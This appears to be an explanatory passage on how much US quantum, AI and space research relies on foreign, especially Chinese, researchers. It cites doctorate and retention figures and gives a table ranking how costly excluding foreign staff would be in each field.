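How much a field loses by shutting out foreign researchers depends on how many of them it needs. Xie and colleagues report that 46% of the roughly 34,000 people who earned American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020 held temporary visas. Chinese students earned 17% of the doctorates, and about 87% of Chinese graduates stay to work in the United States. A rule that drives Chinese students away therefore mostly removes people who would have worked for American employers.

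Comparable figures for AI, quantum and space don't seem to exist, but the differences are large enough for a rough ranking.

| Field | Reliance on foreign researchers | Likely cost of excluding them |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum | Very high; about half the US technical workforce | Immediate shortage of specialists |
| AI | High; foreign students earn more than half of US computer science doctorates | Slower research, and gains for competitors abroad |
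| Space engineering | Low; arms rules already exclude most foreigners | Small, because the industry has adapted |
| Space science | Moderate; missions and telescopes are often international | Lost partners, samples and data |

Quantum companies would have the most trouble replacing lost staff, which is why the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed them to keep their foreign employees. The AI industry is larger and can offer higher salaries, but its leading companies are only months apart, and losing part of a research team could set one back by more time than a rival would gain from a leak. Xie and colleagues found that engineering and computer science faculty were among the most likely to want to avoid federal grants, so fear may already be weakening university AI research.

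American space companies have worked mostly without Chinese staff for decades, so a stricter rule on hiring would change little for them. But the separation between the two countries makes it harder for their satellite operators to talk to each other, according to Donovan, who reports that the United States issues dozens of warnings a day about possible near-misses with Chinese satellites.
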